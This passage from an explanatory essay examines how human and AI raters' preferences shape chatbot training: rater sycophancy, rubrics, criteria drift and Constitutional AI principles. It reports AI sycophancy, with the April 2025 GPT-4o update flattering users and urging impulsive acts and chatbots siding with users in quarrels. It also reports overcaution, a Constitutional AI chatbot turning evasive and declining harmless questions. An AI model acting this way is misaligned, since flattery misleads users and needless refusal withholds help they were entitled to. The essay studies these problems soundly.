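They then took the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one. These are some of the gaps, in percentage points:

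| The user's claim | Anthropic, 2022 | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In many pairs, the two responses were equally agreeable. In the rest, raters preferred the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in Anthropic's dataset and on Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. These percentages don't adjust for length or anything else that might accompany agreement.

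Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. This fits Anthropic's dataset, where the gap nearly vanished for invalid moral claims, but in Arena the gap was larger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. The Arena gap for invalid moral claims could be off by as much as 14 points either way if that group had barely more than 100 comparisons, the cutoff for reporting. The result also depends on a language model's judgment of which moral claims are invalid.

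The raters' roles may explain part of the contrast. Arena's voters chose what they liked, while Community Alignment recruited people from five countries to study differences in values. Arena users who showed no openness to disagreement may have voted for what they had asked for. In the three datasets combined, users who were less open to disagreement more strongly preferred agreeable responses.

Praise is harder to isolate in this data. The closest figures are for valid claims about users' own actions or work, where a response that says "you did that well" may be accurate.

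### Chatbots that take sides in a quarrel

Labels in existing datasets can't show whether agreement caused the rating. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments that randomized whether the chatbot took a person's side.

In one experiment, 804 people imagined that they had written a Reddit post about a personal conflict, such as a dispute over household responsibilities. Reddit users had judged the post's author to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o's reply had supported the author. Participants read either that reply or a version rewritten in the same style to say that the author was wrong. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and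 morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

People then answered questions on numerical scales. The table gives the average for those whose chatbot took their side, compared with those whose chatbot took the other side:

| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | +13% | +13% |
| Trust in its ability | +6% | +8% |
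| Trust in its morals | +6% | +9% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −10% |

When the conversation was about their own conflicts, people rated quality an estimated 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale if the chatbot agreed with them. Judging by the estimate's margin of error, individual ratings varied by about 1.4 points. If so, about 59% of the time, a random person whose chatbot agreed with them would give a higher rating than a random person whose chatbot disagreed. This preference is modest, similar in size to the preference for longer answers in many datasets.

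The experiments show that taking someone's side raises the rating, but not that people overrate sycophantic answers. In the live experiment, the other chatbot was told to condemn whatever the person had done. The researchers had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so this chatbot must often have been unfair and may have deserved a low rating. A fairer comparison would include a chatbot that weighed both sides.

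People may also have given high ratings because the chatbot persuaded them, rather than because it shared an opinion they already had. They reported how right they thought they had been only after reading its reply, and by then the two groups differed a great deal. Someone the chatbot has just convinced has an honest reason to think its advice was good.

Participants in both groups described their chatbot as objective or fair about equally often. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes another experiment, in which people rated sycophantic models as less biased than others. Telling raters to reward objectivity may not help much, because a reply that agrees with them can seem objective.

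### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Ordinary users clicked these buttons to judge replies to their own messages, not just paid raters following guidelines. The buttons don't specify a criterion, so a user may click thumbs-up because the reply was correct, kind or funny.

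Besides adding a reward based on the feedback buttons, the update changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company describes user feedback as "likely amplifying" the shift. It did not publish a test of the same update without the new reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much difference the buttons made.

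OpenAI had tried the model on a small number of users before release, and they seemed to like it. But these trials measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get a thumbs-up, so the trials were unlikely to reveal the problem. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users' response was positive, and later called this the wrong decision. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged it.

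### Political and moral views

Researchers have done much less work on views that raters hold but don't state. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a paper on language models as annotators, cites earlier work by Sap and others which found that people's identities and beliefs affect how they label harmful language. It would not be surprising if they also affected ratings of chatbots, but to measure this, researchers need to know the raters' opinions as well as their choices.

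As with length, an average can hide opposite preferences. Movva and colleagues found that asserting a definite opinion instead of staying neutral lowered a response's win rate in PRISM by 8 percentage points. People may dislike opinionated chatbots, but the average would be the same if the win rate rose by 10 points among the half who shared the opinion and fell by 26 among the half who rejected it.

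Some recent experiments suggest that people don't simply favour chatbots that share their politics. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports an experiment in which 705 Americans rated their trust in news headlines before and after questioning a chatbot about them. Each chatbot had a left-wing or right-wing persona and could use only news sources that matched it. Afterwards, people generally trusted true headlines more and false ones less, even when the chatbot's politics were opposed to theirs. The mismatch made a difference only when a true headline was also politically distant from the person, whose trust in it then rose less.

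He and colleagues measured trust in the headlines, not the quality of the chatbot's answers. People can accept a correction from a source they dislike and still rate it poorly. Participants also changed their minds when the chatbot was wrong, so being open to the other side's chatbot didn't make them good judges of it.

On moral questions, people can agree with an answer's verdict, its reasons or both. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Someone who values caring for others more than achievement would see three replies:

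- One recommended the party because being there shows care for the friend.
- Another recommended the party because it would strengthen the person's reputation.
- The third recommended staying home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

Participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. In 40% of cases, they picked the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. They picked the one that matched both their values and their decision in 31% of cases, and the one that matched only their decision in 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advisers to offer alternatives grounded in values they share.

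That is possible, but the design favours the result. Two of the three advisers always recommended the same option, so people who wanted that option had to split their choices between them. Those two advisers together received 60% of the choices. The dissenting adviser received 40%, only 7 points more than random choice would give. The researchers also inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire instead of asking what they would do. Some people who value friendship would still have stayed home to work, so they agreed with the "opposite" recommendation. The preference for the dissenting adviser disappeared when participants considered using the advisers for new tasks.

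### Is it an error to reward your own view?

Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat, and raters must choose which of two equally clear, polite and well-informed replies is more "aligned with human values". In the first reply, the AI argues that killing animals for food is wrong. In the second, it argues that this is acceptable if the animals have lived well. A rater who holds the first view picks the first reply, and chooses the same way in every similar pair.

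Raters who favor answers that match their own moral views can fairly say they followed the form's instructions, which didn't mention anyone else's values. People who sincerely hold a moral view think it is true, not a personal taste like a fondness for short poems. Raters who judge accuracy also rely on what they believe, and nobody calls it bias when someone who thinks the earth is round prefers answers that say so. If raters had to set their moral beliefs aside, they could judge only by other people's moral beliefs or by a rule such as "stay neutral". But neutrality is a moral position too, which would be obvious if a chatbot treated slavery as an open question. A developer who lets raters interpret the goal as they see fit, as Anthropic did in 2022, has invited them to use their own values.

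A critic can reply that "human values" means what people in general value, and the rater knows that people disagree about meat. Judging how well a reply fits those values is harder than deciding whether one agrees with it. A rater who answers the easier question has not answered the one they were asked, even if they are right about meat. A philosophy teacher who gives the best marks to essays with the correct conclusion makes much the same mistake. The label will also help to train a chatbot for people who don't share the rater's view. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement about the April update, notes that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all.

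The comparison with the teacher works only if "aligned" refers to how well a reply reasons. If it refers to what the reply recommends, the conclusion matters a great deal. The comparison with the round earth is also imperfect. Someone who thinks the sun is yellow from space can look at a photograph taken there and accept that they chose the wrong answer. The argument about meat can't be settled that way, so a developer who calls the rater mistaken needs some other standard.

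The standard for bias can again be the rater's own judgement on reflection. Suppose two raters produce the same labels and are later shown a list of their choices. One might say, "Yes, those are the replies I think are right, and I would choose them again." The other might say, "I was supposed to be thinking about people in general, and I just picked the ones I agreed with." Only the second rater has made an error. So a label's agreement with the rater's own view is not enough to show bias. But the developer still shouldn't treat such labels as a measurement of human values in general, because a chatbot trained on them will tend to argue the majority's side.

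Some systems avoid this by requiring agreement between people who usually disagree. Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to posts, counts a note as helpful only if raters with different political viewpoints approve of it, according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). Neither reply about meat could win under that rule with votes from only one side. The rule rewards answers that most people can accept. That is a reasonable goal for a public notice but a strange one for moral advice, because a correct reply could still offend half of its readers.

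## What changes when the goal is defined

Developers who don't want raters to decide for themselves what "aligned" means can tell them. They can write a definition, ask for separate scores for separate traits, supply a rubric, or let raters ask questions as they work. Any of these could settle how to rate the refund letter that left out the invented illness, but each has a cost:

| Remedy | In the refund example | What the developer gives up |
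|---|---|---|
| Written definition | "Aligned" means helpful without saying anything false | Finding out what raters themselves mean by "aligned" |
| Separate scores | One score for honesty and one for helpfulness | A ready-made overall verdict, since somebody still has to weigh the two |
| Rubric | Two points for asking for a refund, minus three for any false claim | Credit for good qualities that nobody listed, and a good deal of raters' time |
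| Questions from raters | A rater asks whether leaving out the illness counts against the letter | Speed, and the certainty that all raters had the same instructions |

### One meaning or many

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue that the choice between prescriptive and descriptive annotation depends on what the labels are for. A social media company that removes hateful posts needs prescriptive annotation, in which all raters apply its policy whether or not they like it. A researcher who studies what people find hateful needs descriptive annotation, in which raters give their own views. Kirk and colleagues later used these terms for their two-by-two scheme. Röttger and colleagues think either approach can be right. They object mainly to projects that choose neither, because the labels then don't reliably record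 one policy or the range of people's views.

Defining the goal changes what disagreement between raters means. If raters applying a written policy disagree, some of them misapplied it or the policy is unclear, and the developer can fix either problem. If raters are using their own judgement, disagreement may come from slips, different beliefs or different readings of the question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another practical. They would train models for different people where values really differ, but rewrite the question where interpretations differ.

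Recording many views also takes many raters. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that collected ratings from 641 people for only 15 posts. A developer who then trains on the majority label throws away the minority views the project set out to record.

To illustrate the contrast, the researchers had 60 annotators label 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Each group of 20 had different instructions:

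| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question and detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Kappa adjusts agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

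One label was much more common than the other, so chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement in the first group. The group's actual agreement, 73.9%, is only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The short definition did not raise agreement. Raters who had it disagreed about mostly the same posts as raters who used their own judgement, so they probably read the definition and then relied on their own views. A one-line definition of "aligned" may have just as little effect.

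Detailed guidelines worked much better, but they are hard to write and to learn. Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of them in 2021, and even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that projects also rarely record which guideline a rater relied on, so a developer can't tell later which labels came from the written rules and which came from a rater's own judgement in cases the rules didn't cover.

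### Separate scores for separate traits

Raters asked for one overall preference can be forced to make a trade-off without being told how to make it. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer follows the request better, but a refusal is safer. Raters who agree on both points may still pick different answers.

In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Raters agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. When the researchers asked for one overall preference on answers from the same round, agreement was 61.7%. The researchers also inspected a tenth of the labels and approved at least 90% of the separate ones but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

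Conflicts between the traits could account for the whole difference. If raters agreed on 68% of pairs where both traits favoured the same answer and 50% of pairs where the traits conflicted, conflicts in a third of all pairs would lower overall agreement to about 62%. Dai and colleagues don't report how often the traits conflicted.

Separating the scores moves the trade-off from the raters to the developers. Dai and colleagues trained one model to predict helpfulness and another to predict harm, and then trained a chatbot to maximise

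helpfulness − λ × harm

During training, the weight λ rises while the average harm is above the developers' limit and falls when the average is below it. Raters no longer directly decide how much helpfulness a given amount of harm is worth. This is an advantage if the developers have thought about the limit and can defend it. The experiment used a small 2023 model, and the exact agreement rates may not hold for answers from current chatbots, which are rarely so plainly harmful.

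The halo effect also means that separate boxes on a form don't guarantee separate judgements.

### Agreement on the wrong thing

Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell a cautionary tale in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* about researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers focused on getting high agreement between raters and achieved it, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A rule that counts every time somebody gets hurt could produce both results, because it is simple to apply consistently and home videos contain a lot of falls.

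Kraus and Kroll conclude that developers shouldn't try to define vague concepts exhaustively, and should rely more on ideas that most people understand but can't define precisely. That is good advice for anyone who wants to know what viewers find violent, but a broadcaster that has to treat every programme alike may still prefer the strict rule.

A short calculation shows how agreement can rise while measurement gets worse. If raters' errors are independent, one rater's scores correlate with the construct at

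√reliability × c

A strict rule can make raters agree more but make their scores less accurate. The correlation between one rater's scores and the quality being measured is the square root of reliability (the correlation between two raters' scores) times the correlation between the raters' shared standard and that quality. Diederich's essay readers, who had no criteria, had a reliability of .31. If their shared idea of merit was exactly right, one reader's grades would correlate with true merit at √.31, or .56. Suppose a strict rule, such as counting grammatical mistakes, raised reliability to .81, but that standard correlated with merit at only .5. One reader's grades would then correlate with merit at √.81 × .5, or .45.

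Hiring more readers widens the gap. The average rating from nine readers would correlate with merit at .90 without the rule but only .49 with it.

The agreement figures from Röttger and colleagues and from Dai and colleagues therefore show that raters understood the defined questions more similarly, not that the labels measured hatefulness or safety better. The approval rates in *Safe RLHF* are somewhat stronger evidence, because they measure how well the labels matched what the developers wanted. But if the guidelines were wrong, the researchers who approved the labels would probably have made the same mistake.

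### Examples that turn into rules

Worked examples can help explain a definition, but people may copy features of the examples that the developer never meant as part of the rule. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets that test whether models understand language. Crowdworkers wrote the test questions after reading instructions that contained an average of about eight examples.

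For each dataset, the researchers found the most common wording in the examples and counted how often it appeared in the workers' questions. On average, 73% of the examples shared one pattern, and so did about 61% of the questions. In the Quoref dataset, roughly 36% of the examples began with "What is the name", and 59% of the workers' questions followed the same pattern.

One objection is that some tasks naturally produce such patterns. "How long" is an obvious way to begin a question about duration, and it appeared in 88% of the questions in one dataset on that subject. Parmar and colleagues tested this objection by comparing questions collected with and without examples for two of the datasets. The patterns were much less common without examples, so the examples were at least partly responsible. Adding more examples may not solve the problem, since in several datasets with relatively many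 examples, the pattern was more common in the data than in the instructions. The researchers suggest showing each worker a different random selection of examples from a varied pool.

These workers wrote questions and did not rate anything, so the results apply only indirectly to preference labels. Still, worked examples for raters, such as Anthropic's about the dog and the cat, could have the same effect. A developer could test for this by giving different raters different examples and checking whether their labels differ to match.

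### Lawyers with and without a rubric

Rubrics are the most thorough way to define a goal, and the strongest evidence against them comes from a study of legal work. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judge AI-written work on 30 realistic tasks, such as revising a clause in a client's favour or preparing questions for jurors.

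For each task, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 produce work at three levels by instructing it to set six qualities, including precision, completeness and judgement, to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". Each lawyer saw one output from each level. On some tasks the lawyer scored all three with a rubric, and on others the lawyer compared them two at a time and had to pick the better of each pair. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, with points for particular elements and deductions for faults such as invented facts.

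| | Overall comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the intended order, pooling all lawyers | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| How often one lawyer's judgements favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time for each judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The first row pools the lawyers' comparisons, which makes them look more accurate than they were individually. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer independently picks the higher level two thirds of the time, the majority will be right more than nine times in ten. Pooling helped the rubric scores far less. Even when averaged, they put the excellent work above the intermediate work on only 17 of the 30 tasks.

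The rubrics mostly did not distinguish between the outputs. Two outputs compared on a single criterion received the same number of points about three quarters of the time. This would happen if all three versions of a memo covered the points in the rubric but some explained them better, or if the rubric left out what made the better memos better. Yang and colleagues found that 80% of a sample of 84 rubric items related to at least one of the six qualities, but mostly to completeness.

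The experiment therefore shows that these rubrics worked badly on these outputs, and the researchers acknowledge that other rubrics might do better. Developers can test a rubric before relying on it. For *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, researchers made two spreadsheets for each of 109 criteria, one that clearly met the criterion and a copy that they altered to break it. They then ran an AI judge on both. Such a test finds criteria that a judge can't apply, but not criteria that everyone can apply and that have little to do with quality.

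Rubrics also identify specific faults, which comparisons don't. A law firm knows what to fix if it learns that a memo lost points for an invented citation, but not if it learns only that 11 of 17 lawyers preferred another memo.

### How much of the result is length

The excellent outputs were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones, and the higher-level output was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons. A lawyer who always picked the longer output would have been right almost every time, so a preference for length would have looked like good judgement in this experiment. The lawyers were right only two thirds of the time, so they can't have always picked the longer output.

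Yang and colleagues investigated this by reversing which output was longer. For example, if the intermediate output had 1,000 words and the excellent one had 2,000, they generated a new intermediate output of about 3,000 words. Twelve of the original lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs. The excellent output had won 70.3% of the original comparisons but won only 43.7% of the new ones.

To estimate how much length mattered, the researchers assumed that being longer had helped the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it. With L for the effect of length and Q for everything else:

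70.3% = 50% + Q + L

43.7% = 50% + Q − L

Solving these gives 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q. About 66% of the excellent outputs' original advantage over chance was associated with length, with a margin of error from roughly 44% to 94%.

With length balanced, the model implies that the excellent output would win about 57% of comparisons, not far above the 54% for rubric scores. The comparison is rough because the rerun left out pairs of good and intermediate outputs, and because rubric scores might also change if the lengths did. But it suggests that much of the gap between 0.908 and 0.150 could disappear if outputs at the three levels were equally long.

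This doesn't show that length misled the lawyers. A longer memo may cover exceptions that a client needs to know about. The new 3,000-word intermediate output may also have been better than the 1,000-word one it replaced, in which case the lawyers were right to like it more.

The intended order is open to question because it came from an instruction to an AI model. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience had reviewed the method and found the differences realistic. But the seven lawyers with at least 20 years' experience favoured the higher level in only 56% of their comparisons, compared with 74% for those with four to seven years. The groups are small, but the most senior lawyers may not have thought the "excellent" memos were better.

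### The case for an open question

An open question lets raters respond to things that no rubric author thought of. An experienced lawyer may see that an argument would irritate a judge, and a reader may find a poem about a goldfish funny for reasons no rubric would list. Comparisons can capture such reactions even if the rater can't explain them.

The best-known success of an undefined question is the survey item "How is your health in general?" It doesn't specify whether health means fitness, freedom from disease or the ability to get through the day. Idler and Benyamini's *Self-Rated Health and Mortality* (1997) reviewed 27 studies that followed people over time. In nearly all of them, the answers predicted who would die sooner, even after researchers accounted for more specific measures of health. DeSalvo and colleagues pooled similar studies in 2006 and found that people who called their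 health poor had about twice the mortality risk of those who called it excellent. The answers presumably predict mortality because people notice things about their own bodies that a checklist leaves out.

The respondents in this example had private knowledge of what they were rating, which people who rate AI outputs often lack. A user who asked for a refund letter may have comparable knowledge, such as what the airline has already said, but a paid rater who reads someone else's request doesn't.

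The researchers could also check the answers against death records. Without those records, they would have known only that people interpret "health" differently and that their answers vary. They could not have told whether the vague question predicted death better than a list of diagnoses.

Useful outcomes for checking ratings are hard to find, even in fields that seem to have many. Yang and colleagues considered checking lawyers' ratings against who won the case, but the facts or the law can decide a case regardless of how good the brief is. The refund letter has the same problem because the airline's decision depends partly on the fare rules.

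An outcome can also measure the wrong thing. A letter that falsely claims illness might win more refunds than an honest one. A developer who checked ratings of alignment against refunds could then conclude that the raters who preferred the dishonest letter were the better judges. To validate those ratings, the developer would need an outcome that shows whether an answer was aligned, and would therefore still have to define "aligned".

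### Criteria that change as raters work

Even developers who want to define the goal may be unable to do so in advance. For *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine people experienced in building AI products use a tool for checking outputs. Most worked on the same task, in which a model picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. The participants chose criteria, graded outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and saw how well automatic checks matched their grades.

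The participants' criteria kept changing, which the researchers call criteria drift. Some participants added a criterion after seeing a new kind of mistake. Others reinterpreted one they already had. Two of them first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to accept outputs in which most items were proper nouns. Another had ruled out hashtags, but became unsure what that rule meant after seeing an output that listed "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

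One participant sometimes gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A consistency check would have counted this in the participant's favour, even though the grade no longer matched what the participant thought.

It isn't clear whether the later criteria were better. A person who relaxes a rule after reading 20 outputs may have realised that the rule was too strict, or may have got used to the model's mistakes. The study was small, and each session allowed at most 40 minutes with the tool. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would stop changing with more time, because people adapt them to the outputs they see, and a new model will produce different outputs.

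Developers can deal with some of this by having raters look at a sample of outputs before anyone writes the rubric, and by regrading early items whenever a criterion changes. But scores from different versions of a rubric aren't comparable, so a developer who revises the rubric for each new model can't use the scores to tell whether the models are improving.

Letting raters ask questions is another way to handle cases that the guidelines missed. Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds with a researcher available to answer questions. The best evidence that this helps comes from surveys rather than ratings of AI outputs. In surveys, explanations raised accuracy on complicated cases from 27% to 87%. Practice rounds also come too early to catch much of the drift that Shankar and colleagues saw, since raters may not see a puzzling case until their second day.

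If raters can ask questions throughout, the developer should send each answer to everyone, or raters will end up with different instructions. Someone also has to decide each answer, and the developer may not have considered the question until a rater asks it, for example whether the refund letter should have included the illness.

### AI raters with a general principle

Developers increasingly use AI models as raters, and may leave the goal undefined for them too. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how fully the goal needs to be defined for such a rater. They gave a language model pairs of responses and a principle for choosing between them, then trained preference models, which work like reward models, on its choices.

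Some principles targeted five specific traits, such as a stated desire for power. Others used general criteria, such as which response was "less risky for humanity in the long run", without defining what is good or risky for humanity. In the best-controlled comparison, the AI rater rated the same responses to the same questions under both sets of principles.

Kundu and colleagues then tested whether the preference models scored harmless answers above risky ones. For some traits, the general principles worked nearly as well as the specific ones. They worked worst for statements in which an AI insists on its own identity, which have a less obvious connection to the good of humanity. On these, the preference models scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time. The general principles also seemed to work only in the largest preference model, which had 175 billion parameters.

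When the researchers trained a chatbot on the general principles alone, it became evasive. When asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, it responded that it wasn't designed to advise on such questions and recommended human experts. Adding human judgements of helpfulness to the training data prevented this evasiveness.

The evasive chatbot's rating for harmlessness depended on how the term was defined. A program that scored conversations only for harm rated it the least harmful of three chatbots. Crowdworkers comparing replies for harmlessness were told to penalise evasion when both replies were harmless, and in their comparisons the evasive chatbot fell behind as training continued.

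Later results also suggest that AI raters can work without detailed criteria. Yang and colleagues gave their legal tasks to eight AI models. All eight recovered the intended order better when they chose the answer that "better satisfies the task" than when they used the rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 favoured the higher level in 89% of comparisons without rubrics and 47% with them. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 60% and 43%.

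Part of GPT-5.4's trouble with rubrics came from deductions. It gave better outputs more points for their merits, but also took more points off for their faults, perhaps because longer outputs have more room for faults. On average, the excellent outputs scored slightly lower than the intermediate ones.

The high scores on comparisons need the same caution as the lawyers' scores, because an AI rater that always preferred the longer answer would have scored 99%. Yang and colleagues tried to predict the raters' choices from visible features such as answer length, headings and sentence length. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their predictions scored 0.67 for the lawyers, 0.57 for GPT-5.4 and 0.75 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

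*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares AI alignment with legal interpretation. It discusses Kundu and colleagues' concern that an AI rater given a vague principle, such as "good for humanity", will fill in the principle's meaning from its training data. The rater may then favour views that are common in that data, and developers may not notice before they release the system.

Human raters who understand a principle differently will disagree with one another, which gives the developer some warning. A single AI rater may apply the same interpretation to every pair, so its labels could look very consistent even if hardly anyone shares that interpretation. Using several models would help only if they interpret the principle differently, and models trained on similar text may not.
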